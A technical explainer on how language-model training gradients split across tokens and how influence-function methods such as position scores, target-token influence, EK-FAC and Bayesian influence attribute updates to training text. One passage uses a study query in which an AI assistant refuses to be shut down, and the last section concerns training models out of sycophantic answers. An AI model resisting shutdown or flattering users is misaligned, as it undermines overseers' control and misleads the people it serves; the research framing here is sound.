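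For a text of $n$ tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of $n$ outer products, each of rank at most one, so its rank is at most $n$. Katz and colleagues checked this for GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on 100 short prompts, computing the loss only on the prediction after the last token. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 per cent of the time, so almost every position added an independent direction to the gradient, although most of the backward signals were close to zero.

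### The error signal and the factor 1 − p

Backpropagation starts at the logits. If the correct next token at position $t$ is $y$, the loss there is

$$\ell_t=-\log p(y)=-u_y+\log\sum_w\exp(u_w)$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $u_w$ is $p(w)$, so

$$\frac{\partial\ell_t}{\partial u_w}=p(w)-\mathbf 1[w=y]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. This vector is the *error signal*. In the four-word example, the model gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the error signal is −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If it continues with "that", the error signal is 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and −0.92. A training step pushes the logits in the opposite direction, raising the correct word and lowering the others.

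The error signal's entry for the correct token is $-(1-p(y))$, and its other entries are positive and add up to $1-p(y)$. With a large vocabulary, the signal's length therefore lies between about $1-p(y)$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p(y))$, however the model spreads the remaining probability. The length is between 0.010 and 0.014 for a target with probability 0.99, and between 0.90 and 1.27 for one with probability 0.1. A confidently predicted token therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient as a target, though it may still affect the gradient as context.

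Measuring output influence with a logit score avoids this factor. In ordinary training it is part of the update, although a loss based on log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would cancel it.

The error signal then passes through the network, which can stretch or shrink it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, study reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and a reward determines how strongly each one counts. Assuming that each layer can stretch or shrink the signal only within fixed limits, they prove that the size of the gradient of one token's loss with respect to any layer's activations lies between two multiples of $1-p$. These bounds can be very loose. If each layer could change the signal's length by up to 10 per cent in either direction, the upper bound after 30 layers would be several hundred times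 the lower one.

Their measurements are more convincing. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, the gradient norm over all the weights was roughly proportional to $1-p$. Updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating only on those likely tokens did. In a normal update, which combines the gradients of many thousands of tokens, the unlikely tokens can therefore dominate even the changes in the likely tokens' probabilities.

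A token produces a large error signal when the model gives it a low probability, but that token may be unimportant to the meaning. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to sort the tokens of reference answers into those that carried the core reasoning and those that were interchangeable wording. They then measured each token's probability under Qwen3-4B-Base. The core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while interchangeable wording dominated at low ones. If an answer uses "hence" where the model predicted "so", "hence" may produce a larger gradient than the correct number that follows.

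### How errors reach earlier positions

Below the logits, the backward signal at the final vector $z_t$ is the sum of the unembedding rows, each multiplied by its entry in the error signal. Ignoring the final normalisation, this gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell_t}{\partial z_t}=-(1-p(y))\,W_y+\sum_{w\ne y}p(w)\,W_w$$

where $W_w$ is the row for word $w$. The correct token usually dominates this sum. To test how much of the update the correct token accounts for, Katz and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL without running backpropagation. They multiplied the embedding of the new answer by the layer's input at the last position of the prompt and added the result to one feedforward matrix. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as established editing methods. It did worse on paraphrases than ROME, one of those methods.

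From position $t$, the error also travels back to every earlier position that attention read from. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to an attention head's output $h_i$, the derivative with respect to the value vector at position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}\,g_i$$

Attention weights scale the errors sent back to the value vectors, just as they scale the values in the forward pass. If the head at position 9 gives 0.7 of its attention to position 2, the value vector at position 2 receives 0.7 of the error signal $g_9$. Errors also return through the keys.

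*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) shows that attention sinks can make the gradient uneven across positions, because they send errors from throughout a text back to its first token. In six models of 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first position, measured at the input to the attention layers, was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 positions. The excess came through the keys and especially the values. The gradient for the first query is exactly zero because the first token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect.

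A large backward signal at a position can therefore reflect how attention routes information, and the token there may contribute little. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a model whose attention heads collect information about a sentence at its punctuation marks. The term at a full stop might then be large, even though replacing the full stop would change the update less than replacing a noun. The term at position $i$ depends on two things:

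- The input $s_i$ contains information from the tokens up to and including $i$. In the first attention layer it contains only token $i$ and its position, and higher layers mix in the earlier tokens.
- The backward signal $b_i$ contains errors from the predictions at position $i$ and later. In the last feedforward layer it contains only the error at $i$, because no later position reads that layer's output.

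In a second experiment on GPT-2 XL, Katz and colleagues set a new answer for prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays for" and computed the loss only at the last position. The backward signal was still strong at the subject's tokens in the early layers. It was also strong at the last token around the second quarter of the layers, and close to zero almost everywhere else.

### Three routes, and "President George Washington"

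A token in the middle of a text affects the gradient in three ways. As a target, it determines which entry of the error signal is negative at the position before it. As the input at its own position, it helps determine $s_i$ and the prediction made there. As context, it changes the keys and values that later positions attend to, which changes the inputs and errors at those positions.

If the whole training text is "President George Washington", with one token per word, the loss covers two predictions, "George" from the position of "President" and "Washington" from the position of "George". Nothing follows "Washington", so the backward signal at its position is zero. The gradient of a matrix in the middle of the network therefore has two terms, one for each of the other two positions.

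| Token | Term at "President" | Term at "George" |
|---|---|---|
| "President" | Determines the layer's input and affects both predictions | Contributes to the layer's input through attention and affects the prediction of "Washington" |
| "George" | Acts as the target and also affects the error that returns from the next position | Contributes to the layer's input and affects the prediction of "Washington" |
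| "Washington" | Affects the error that returns from the next position | Acts as the target |

All three tokens affect both terms, so removing the term at "George" from the gradient would differ from removing "George" from the text. Removing the gradient term would keep the part of the gradient that trains the model to predict "George" and remove most of the part that trains it to predict "Washington".

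The main gradient term for learning to predict "George" comes from the position of "President", because the model makes the prediction from the vector at that position. The layer's input there represents "President", and the backward signal contains the unembedding row for "George" with a negative coefficient. After the update, an input resembling "President" moves the output towards "George". Grosse and colleagues point out that this shifts their heatmaps by one token. In a passage about Thanksgiving that helped their model answer that the first president was George Washington, the highlight often falls on the word before "George". In such position scores, the token the model was learning to predict is one place to the right of the highlighted token.

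A token also affects the gradient as context for later predictions. Suppose the model gives "George" a probability of 0.1 after "President", and "Washington" a probability of 0.95 after "President George". The target entries of the two error signals are −0.9 and −0.05, so the prediction of "Washington" contributes little. Without "George", the model predicts "Washington" directly after "President". If it gives "Washington" a probability of 0.05 there, the target entry is −0.95, so "George" was keeping this error small. Gradient influence compares the gradients with and without "George", so it counts the larger error, which does not appear in any term of the original gradient.

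### Learning for the next prediction and for later ones

To separate the errors inside each backward signal, imagine that every position has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, and that all the copies happen to be equal. The gradient then splits into pairs of a position where the model computes something and a position where the result affects a loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{t>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_t\Big)$$

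The seven-token water sentence has six predictions and 21 pairs of a position and a prediction that the computation there affects. In six of these pairs, the prediction is made at the same position. In the other 15, it is made at a later position, and the computation affects it through attention.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much the pairs with $t>i$ matter. They described two ways a model could come to hold information at one position that helps at later ones. In *pre-caching*, gradients from later losses train the model to compute something that doesn't help predict the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained models "myopically", stopping the gradient before it reached the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic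 model can still use those vectors, but later losses cannot train the computations that produced them.

The first experiment used a task in which it helps to prepare for later positions. Each input is a random number $x_n$. The correct output is usually $x_n$, but sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ does not help at position $n$ but saves work later. A normally trained two-layer model learned to compute it there, even when the sum was the correct output only 1 per cent of the time. When the sum was correct 30 per cent of the time, the model's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

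The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the normal model at the start of a text and fell behind as the text grew longer. Another model, which used the normal model's vectors for earlier positions but was trained only to predict the next token, reached 3.26. Preparing for later tokens thus raised the normal model's next-token loss by only about 0.02.

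The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Myopic training began after these models had been pretrained normally, so the result doesn't show how they would have developed without pre-caching from the start. But it does suggest that the small gap in GPT-2 may understate the effect in larger models.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two kinds of pair compete. They added an extra slot after every token and made the model predict from that slot, while later positions mostly read from the token itself. This lowered validation loss in models of every size tested, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the largest model, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra slot but no separation reached 2.410, so the extra computation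 accounts for most of the gain and the separation for about 0.02. Competition between the roles seems to be real but modest.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

Weights have no position, so training at one position also changes what the model computes at all the others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add this effect to the analysis. They choose one vector in the residual stream, say the one at "of" in "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" after the second block, and split the whole gradient around it:

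- The *direct* part passes through that vector from the loss for the next token, "hydrogen".
- The *pre-cached* part passes through it from the losses for later tokens, "and" and "oxygen".
- The *shared* part reaches the weights without passing through it. For example, it includes what the model learns from predicting "composed" after "is".

The training gradient can be split into three parts by running backpropagation twice, once normally and once with the chosen vector treated as a constant. The gradient from the second run is the shared part. Subtracting it from the normal gradient leaves the direct and pre-cached parts, which come from different losses. The three parts add up exactly to the full training gradient.

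This split explains how a model can learn a feature that does not help it predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on sequences whose first ten tokens were random and whose last ten depended on counts from the first half. Tracking the counts does not help during the random half, because nothing can predict those tokens. The researchers blocked pre-caching with myopic training and blocked sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. In the random half, the models represented the relevant features worst when both were blocked, and allowing either one improved the representation. In a harder version, the second half depended on which tokens had most often followed the token "A". Myopic models could not learn this task, because it requires one attention layer to prepare information for another.

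In the next test, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. Models of this kind represent both the squares that affect which moves are legal next and those that do not. The researchers then trained the model again from the same starting weights and on the same data, and measured at every step how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of the board.

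For squares that affected the next move, the direct part had a clear positive influence, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.85 to 12.38. For the other squares, the interval was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero. The pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) were positive for these other squares, so the model learned them from other predictions. The model also represented them less accurately, as expected if they lacked direct training. The experiment used a single training seed, so it doesn't measure variation between runs.

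On short children's stories, a four-layer model trained by Rofin and colleagues had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is six times what Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. The models differ in size, data and length of training, but the definition of "myopic" may also matter. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient before the key and value matrices, so those matrices could still learn how to read earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after them, which removes that training too. If so, their gap includes the effect of losing that training as well as the loss of pre-caching. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to read from the myopic models as from the normal ones, so the models could learn simple syntax mainly from direct gradients.

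Retraining a model as large as Gemma 2 2B would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the finished model and measured the change in the next prediction and in later ones. Under simplifying assumptions, the ratio of later to immediate change approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the final weights. This method infers influence during training from ablations of a fixed model, and it does not cover earlier stages of training. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code, mathematics or text structure. Features with high ratios were also less useful for predicting tokens several steps ahead, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation of such predictions.

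### Early gradients count which tokens occur together

At the start of training, the gradient can be written simply in terms of token counts. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer without feedforward layers, in which every token enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If all the weights start at zero, the model gives every token in a vocabulary of size $N$ the probability $1/N$. At each position, the gradient of the output matrix is the outer product of the current token's vector and the error signal. In the current token's row, this product is $1/N - 1$ in the next token's column and $1/N$ in every other column.

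Averaging over the training data therefore counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. After $n$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $n\eta B$, where

$$B_{vw}=P(v)\Big(P(w\mid v)-\frac1N\Big)$$

$P(v)$ is the frequency of token $v$, and $P(w\mid v)$ is how often $w$ follows it. If "President" makes up 0.1 per cent of the tokens and "George" follows it a fifth of the time, the entry is almost exactly 0.0002. In Im and colleagues' data, the high-scoring pairs included "red" and "truck".

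The other matrices start changing later because the backward signal reaches them through the output matrix, which is zero before the first step. The value matrices therefore receive their first update at the second step. Attention is still uniform and averages over all the earlier tokens, so the value matrices also learn associations between words that occur further apart, such as "fish" and "pond". The matrices that determine the attention scores first change at the third step, once the values differ between tokens. They combine these longer-range counts with a measure of which words are interchangeable, such as "happy" and "sad", which tend to follow the same words.

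These formulas are the leading terms of an expansion, and the error grows as training continues. Im and colleagues compared the formulas with the weights of a three-layer model they trained on children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a learning rate of 0.005, their theorem guarantees the approximation for only about five steps. In practice, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At ten times that learning rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

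The same statistics matched the relationships between tokens in early checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a standard transformer with feedforward layers, except for the attention weights in its first layer. The match weakened during training, starting in the lower layers, partly because the error signal changed. At the start, every target has a probability $p$ close to zero, so the error $1-p$ is nearly the same for all targets and frequent pairs dominate the gradient. Once the model has learned that "George" often follows "President", each further occurrence of the pair contributes less, and more of the gradient comes from tokens that pair counts do not predict.

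## Measuring how training tokens influence an update

Influence functions compare the training gradient of a whole text with a query. Grosse and colleagues divided the result among the text's tokens in three ways, which can highlight different words. Later tools use variations of two of these methods.

### Influence functions step by step

An influence function estimates how a model's answer to a query would change if one training text had slightly more weight in training. Let $f(\theta)$ again be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. The calculation has four steps:

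1. Compute the query gradient $\nabla_\theta f$, the direction in which moving the weights raises the answer's probability fastest.
2. Multiply it by the inverse of a curvature matrix, which gives the vector $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$. The matrix $G$ describes how sharply the loss on the training data rises when the weights move, and $\lambda$ is a small constant called the damping.
3. Compute the training gradient $\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$ of the text $x$.
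4. Take the inner product and reverse its sign:

$$\mathcal I(x)=-v^\top\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

A positive result means that more weight on the text would make the answer more likely.

The inverse comes from differentiating the condition for a minimum. Suppose the trained weights minimise the average loss $J$ over all $N$ training texts. Adding the text $x$ with a small weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to a point where $\nabla J+\epsilon\nabla L(x)=0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(x)=0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. The weights therefore move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x)$, and the chain rule gives the rate of change of $f$. One extra copy of the text corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$.

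A model with two weights shows what the inverse does. Its curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the query gradient is (2, 1), and the training gradient is (−1, −1). Without the curvature, the text would score $2+1=3$, mostly through the first weight. With it, the score is $2/10+1/0.1=10.2$, almost entirely through the second, because the rest of the training data constrains that weight much less. Damping limits the effect of such low-curvature directions, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the score falls to 5.2.

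The curvature correction makes a clear difference. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 training texts for the ones that most helped an 810-million-parameter model complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". With the correction, 36 of the top 50 texts contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 when they used plain inner products of gradients.

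The curvature matrix of a large model is too big to write out, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. Each position's gradient is the outer product of a layer's input and a backward signal, so for each layer EK-FAC stores one matrix describing how the inputs vary together and another for the backward signals. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while these two matrices have 17 million. EK-FAC then uses gradients summed over whole texts to correct the curvature along each direction that the two matrices define.

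Researchers fit this approximation once per model and compute $v$ once per query. Most of the remaining compute goes to the training gradients, since calculating them for an entire training corpus would take about as much as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the vectors $v$ to keep hundreds in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them.

### A local estimate

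The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum, which is not true of large neural networks. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so $H$ may have no inverse. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the loss may then curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which is computed by treating the logits as linear functions of the weights near their current values. $G$ never has negative curvature, so the damped matrix $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse.

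The replacement also means that the score now approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which is the result of lowering the loss on $x$ while a penalty keeps the model's predictions and weights close to where training left them. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched this function much better than plain inner products did, but they did not test how well the function reflects real training. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations, such as the formation of a new circuit that needs several layers to change together.

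EK-FAC scores agree only moderately with the changes in loss measured by repeating training runs. In *dattri-LLM*, a paper about a software library for tracing outputs to training data, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three existing models on 512 further passages for 16 updates. They then repeated each run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The correlation between the scores and the measured changes in loss was 0.66 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.40 for OLMo-3-7B.

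A method that follows each passage's effect through the later optimiser steps reached 0.85 on GPT-2. It took 1,137 seconds for 64 queries, against 17 for EK-FAC, and ran out of memory on the two larger models. Compressed versions of the method reached 0.64 and 0.63 on those models. Much of the error therefore seems to come from ignoring the rest of the training run.

Influence can also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to match animals and plants with their features. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. The "dog" example improved its performance on "sparrow" in the first stage and worsened it in the second. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. Removing an example only while its influence was greatest changed the loss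 more than removing it at other times. An influence score computed at the final weights can therefore be negative for a text that helped the model earlier.

### The position score

The simplest token score uses the fact that the training gradient is a sum of terms, one for each position. Taking the inner product of $v$ with each term separately gives the *position score*:

$$P_i=-\sum_\ell b_{\ell,i}^\top\,V_\ell\,s_{\ell,i}$$

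Here $s_{\ell,i}$ is the input to layer $\ell$ at position $i$, $b_{\ell,i}$ is the backward signal there, and $V_\ell$ is the part of $v$ for that layer, reshaped to match its weight matrix. The position scores add up to the influence of the whole text. Computing them takes no extra passes through the network, because the ordinary backward pass already produces $b$ and $s$.

Grosse and colleagues used this score for most of their heatmaps but warn that it does not measure the counterfactual effect of the token at that position, because each term also depends on earlier tokens and later predictions.

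The scores helped them find the sentence or paragraph that mattered, but they learned little from the sign of an individual token's score. One possible reason is that each position's score adds up the effects of several predictions, which can partly cancel.

### Target-token influence

The other two scores start from a change to the text and treat a token's roles as target and context separately. To erase a token as a target, Grosse and colleagues drop the loss for predicting it and leave the token visible to later predictions. Because the loss is a sum, this removes exactly one term from the training gradient. The *target-token influence* is the contribution of that term:

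$$T_t=v^\top\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Computing this directly would take a separate backward pass for every token. But the formula is also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the weights move along $v$. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate it by comparing the log-probabilities at two nearby settings of the weights:

$$T_t\approx\frac{\log p_{\theta'}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\delta},\qquad\theta'=\theta+\delta v$$

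where $\delta$ is a small number. One forward pass at each setting gives the scores of all the targets in the text. Suppose that $\delta=0.01$ and that moving to $\theta'$ raises the log-probability of "hydrogen" in a training text from −0.700 to −0.694. Its score is $0.006/0.01=0.6$. If the log-probability of "is" falls from −0.3000 to −0.3001, its score is −0.01.

The shortcut works because the inner product is symmetric. If a small change to the weights that makes the query's answer more likely also makes "hydrogen" more likely in the training text, then training on "hydrogen" makes the query's answer more likely.

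Target-token influences also add up to the influence of the whole text, but they group the effects differently from position scores. The water sentence has 21 effects, each of the computation at one token on the prediction of a later token. The position score at "of" combines three of them, the effects of the computation there on predicting "hydrogen", "and" and "oxygen". The target-token influence of "hydrogen" combines four, the effects of the computations at "Water", "is", "composed" and "of" on predicting it. The two scores share only the effect of the computation at "of" on predicting "hydrogen".

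### Input-token influence

To erase a token as context, Grosse and colleagues set its embedding to zero, the definition they found unsatisfying. For the calculation, they multiply the embedding of token $i$ by a number $c$ and measure how the influence of the text changes as $c$ moves away from 1. The *input-token influence* is

$$C_i=v^\top\nabla_\theta\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\log p_\theta(x)\right]_{c=1}$$

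This is a mixed derivative, taken once with respect to the scale of the embedding and once with respect to the weights. The order makes no difference, so the researchers first compute the derivative with respect to $c$ and then compare its values at the same two settings of the weights:

$$C_i\approx\frac1\delta\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\log p_{\theta'}(x)-\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\log p_\theta(x)\right)$$

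One backward pass at each setting gives the scores of all the context tokens.

The derivative inside the brackets equals $e_i\cdot\partial\log p_\theta(x)/\partial e_i$, which is the gradient-times-input formula applied to the log-probability of the whole training text instead of a single prediction. The input-token influence therefore measures how this sensitivity changes when the weights move towards the query's answer. If the sensitivity for "Water" rises from 1.20 to 1.23 with $\delta=0.01$, its influence score is $(1.23-1.20)/0.01=3$. A token with a large sensitivity can still score close to zero if that sensitivity barely changes.

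Like gradient times input, the score only extrapolates from a small change in scale. Many models also normalise the length of each vector before passing it to a layer, which cancels part of the effect of rescaling. Because the gradient is not a linear function of the embeddings, the input-token influences may not add up to the influence of the text.

### Three heatmaps of one passage

Grosse and colleagues compared the three scores on the passage about hydrogen cars, using a 52-billion-parameter model, the prompt "Water is composed of" and the answer "hydrogen and oxygen".

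| Score | Calculation for each text, once $v$ is known | Word highlighted in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Position score | One ordinary backward pass | "of" |
| Target-token influence | Forward passes at two settings of the weights | "hydrogen" |
| Input-token influence | Backward passes at two settings of the weights | "water" |

The model predicts "hydrogen" from the position of "of", though "of" itself looks irrelevant to the query. Target-token influence attributes what the model learns at that position to "hydrogen". Input-token influence identifies the word that indicates which substance the sentence is about.

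The scores can differ even more for the first and last tokens of a text. If the water sentence were the whole training text, "oxygen" would be only a target, so its position score and input-token influence would be zero, but its target-token influence could be large. "Water" would be only context and have no target-token influence.

A second comparison used the query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. One of the most influential texts describes a man dying of thirst in the desert who comes across a snake. The position score highlighted words such as "he" and "well", while the target-token influence highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink", which relate more clearly to survival.

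Grosse and colleagues conclude only that the target and input scores could help identify the influential tokens. Their caution is reasonable because the comparison depends on how plausible the highlighted words look. A stronger test would be to change "water" in the passage, recompute the training gradient and check whether the text's influence changed as predicted.

The position score is more practical when there are many queries, because the backward pass for a training text doesn't depend on the query. Researchers can run that pass once and compare its result with many vectors $v$. The other two scores need a new pass at $\theta'$ for each query, because $\theta'$ depends on $v$.

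### Position scores in dattri-LLM

The dattri-LLM library computes token scores with the same formula as the position score. It covers the linear layers in both attention and feedforward blocks, whereas Grosse and colleagues used only the feedforward layers. Users can apply EK-FAC, a simpler version called K-FAC, or no curvature correction.

The scores require little extra work if the library keeps the inputs and backward signals separate. For short texts, this also takes less memory than storing the full gradient matrix. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two sets of vectors for a 512-token text contain about 4 million numbers, while the matrix contains about 17 million. Above 2,048 tokens, the matrix is smaller, but building it adds the positions together, so the separate token scores are lost.

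Liu and colleagues illustrated the token scores with three examples from Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model. In one, the query was a sentence about a stingray that feeds on "caridean shrimp", and the training text described the animal's diet. Without a curvature correction, the highest scores fell on part of "hunts", "mask" and two occurrences of "of". With a K-FAC or EK-FAC correction, they fell on "of caridean", just before "shrimp". Position scores should be high there if the model is learning to predict "shrimp".

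In another example, the query was about the city where Michael Jordan went to school, and the training text contained the answer, Wilmington. Both curvature-corrected methods gave the highest score to the first part of the city's name, "Wil", and the second highest to "in". These scores include the effect of learning to begin the name at "in" and to finish it at "Wil". The uncorrected method reversed the order of these two tokens and also gave noticeable scores to words throughout the paragraph.

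The curvature correction can change the sign of a text's total influence. For a query about the band Slayer, a passage about one of the band's albums had a negative total without the correction and a positive total with either version of it, EK-FAC or K-FAC. All three methods gave the first part of the band's name the highest score in the passage. That score was 3.6 times the next highest without the correction, 7.3 times with EK-FAC and 35.7 times with K-FAC.

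These examples suggest that the correction removes some irrelevant highlights, but Liu and colleagues did not test the token scores by changing individual tokens. They removed whole passages when they repeated the training. A method could rank passages well and still divide each passage's influence badly among its tokens.

### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* computes its scores for pairs of training and query tokens without an inverse curvature matrix. The method starts at the trained weights and takes many small, noisy steps around them. Each step moves towards lower training loss, with a pull back towards the starting point and some random noise. Along the way, the method records the loss on every token and then calculates

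$$B_{s,r}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_s,\ell_r)$$

where $\ell_s$ is the loss for predicting training token $s$ and $\ell_r$ is the loss for predicting query token $r$.

Suppose the loss on "hydrogen" at three steps is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the training text and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in the query. The two losses rise together, with a covariance of 0.01, so $B_{s,r}$ is −0.01. The negative sign means that more weight on the training token would lower the query token's loss.

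This score closely resembles target-token influence, because each training token enters the score through the loss for predicting it. If the loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, the leading term of the covariance is the ordinary damped influence formula, and $B_{s,r}$ is approximately the target-token influence for a one-token query, with the sign reversed. The covariance also includes higher-order effects that the gradient formula leaves out. The preceding tokens affect a token's loss, but the method does not separately score their role as context.

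Each sampling step requires forward passes over all the training texts and queries. A speed comparison used 2,000 steps, 400 training texts of 150 tokens each, and 18 queries. The Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting the curvature, a step needed only once per model, so its speed disadvantage shrinks as the number of texts and queries grows.

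The researchers overstate the difference when they argue that the older methods would need a separate scoring pass for every token, making comparisons between individual tokens impractical. The finite-difference method used by Grosse and colleagues scores all the targets in a training text at once. But it needs a separate vector $v$ for each query token, so a complete table of training and query tokens still takes a lot of computation for long answers.

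The evidence for the token scores is a set of examples from Pythia-2.8B. Pairs of tokens with strongly related losses included "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". For these examples, the researchers varied only the attention weights and used correlations so that tokens with highly variable losses would not dominate. The pairs are plausible, but correlated losses between related words may not show how much a training token would change the model in a real update.

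To test the method on whole examples, the researchers retrained models on random subsets of the data and compared the resulting losses with the method's predictions. It performed about as well as EK-FAC on a small image classifier. On Pythia-14M, a language model, its average correlation with the measured losses was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain inner products of gradients. The 0.11 was the best result from a wide search over the sampling settings, which the researchers say are not yet well understood for language models.

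### Bidirectional updates

Target-token influence compares log-probabilities before and after a small move towards the query's answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use a similar approach with larger changes. They take a text that the model generated and make two new versions of the model, one after ten training steps that make the text more likely and one after ten steps that make it less likely. The score of a training token is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two versions:

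$$D_t=\big|\log p_{\theta_-}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_+}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big|$$

The updates use a rough curvature correction that treats each weight separately. For very small steps, moving in both directions gives a more accurate derivative than moving in one, because second-order effects cancel. But the response may no longer be linear after ten steps.

The absolute value also discards the sign. If the update towards the generated text raises the log-probability of one training token by 0.2 and lowers that of another by 0.2, both tokens get the same score. A heatmap would highlight them equally, even though the first supports the generated text and the second works against it.

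The method needs no training gradients, but it needs two full passes over the training corpus for each generated text. Berdoz and colleagues consider this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. They tested the method on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of books.

They first took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With the top ten Wikipedia passages, the average change was 78 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for passages chosen by keyword search and 9 per cent for random ones. With only the top passage, keyword search produced a larger change, 159 per cent compared with 134. This measure ignores whether the probability rose or fell, so it cannot show whether the passages supported the generated text.

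Retraining gave stronger evidence. For four texts generated by the model trained on books, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and trained the model again from scratch. The loss on the generated texts was consistently higher than after removing passages selected by competing methods, so the removed passages had helped the model produce those texts.

The token-level evidence consists only of examples. In one, the model was given the prompt "Ancient Rome." and generated a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome". The highest-ranked training passage contained the same phrase, and the tokens in that phrase had the largest scores. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether these tokens caused the passage's influence.

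### Projecting onto the whole update

Researchers sometimes want to know which tokens dominate an update without choosing a query. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, did this while training models to stop producing sycophantic answers, which repeat the user's opinion back to them. Their metric projects the gradient of each token's loss onto the gradient of the total loss:

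$$\rho_t=w_t\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell\rVert^2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the total loss, $\ell_t$ is the loss for token $t$, and $w_t$ is the rate at which $\ell$ changes with $\ell_t$, which is 1 when the total is a simple sum. The scores add up to 1, but an individual score can be negative or greater than 1. For example, if two tokens have the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the total is (2, 1), and their scores are 1.2 and −0.2. The second score is negative because that token's gradient points partly against the total.

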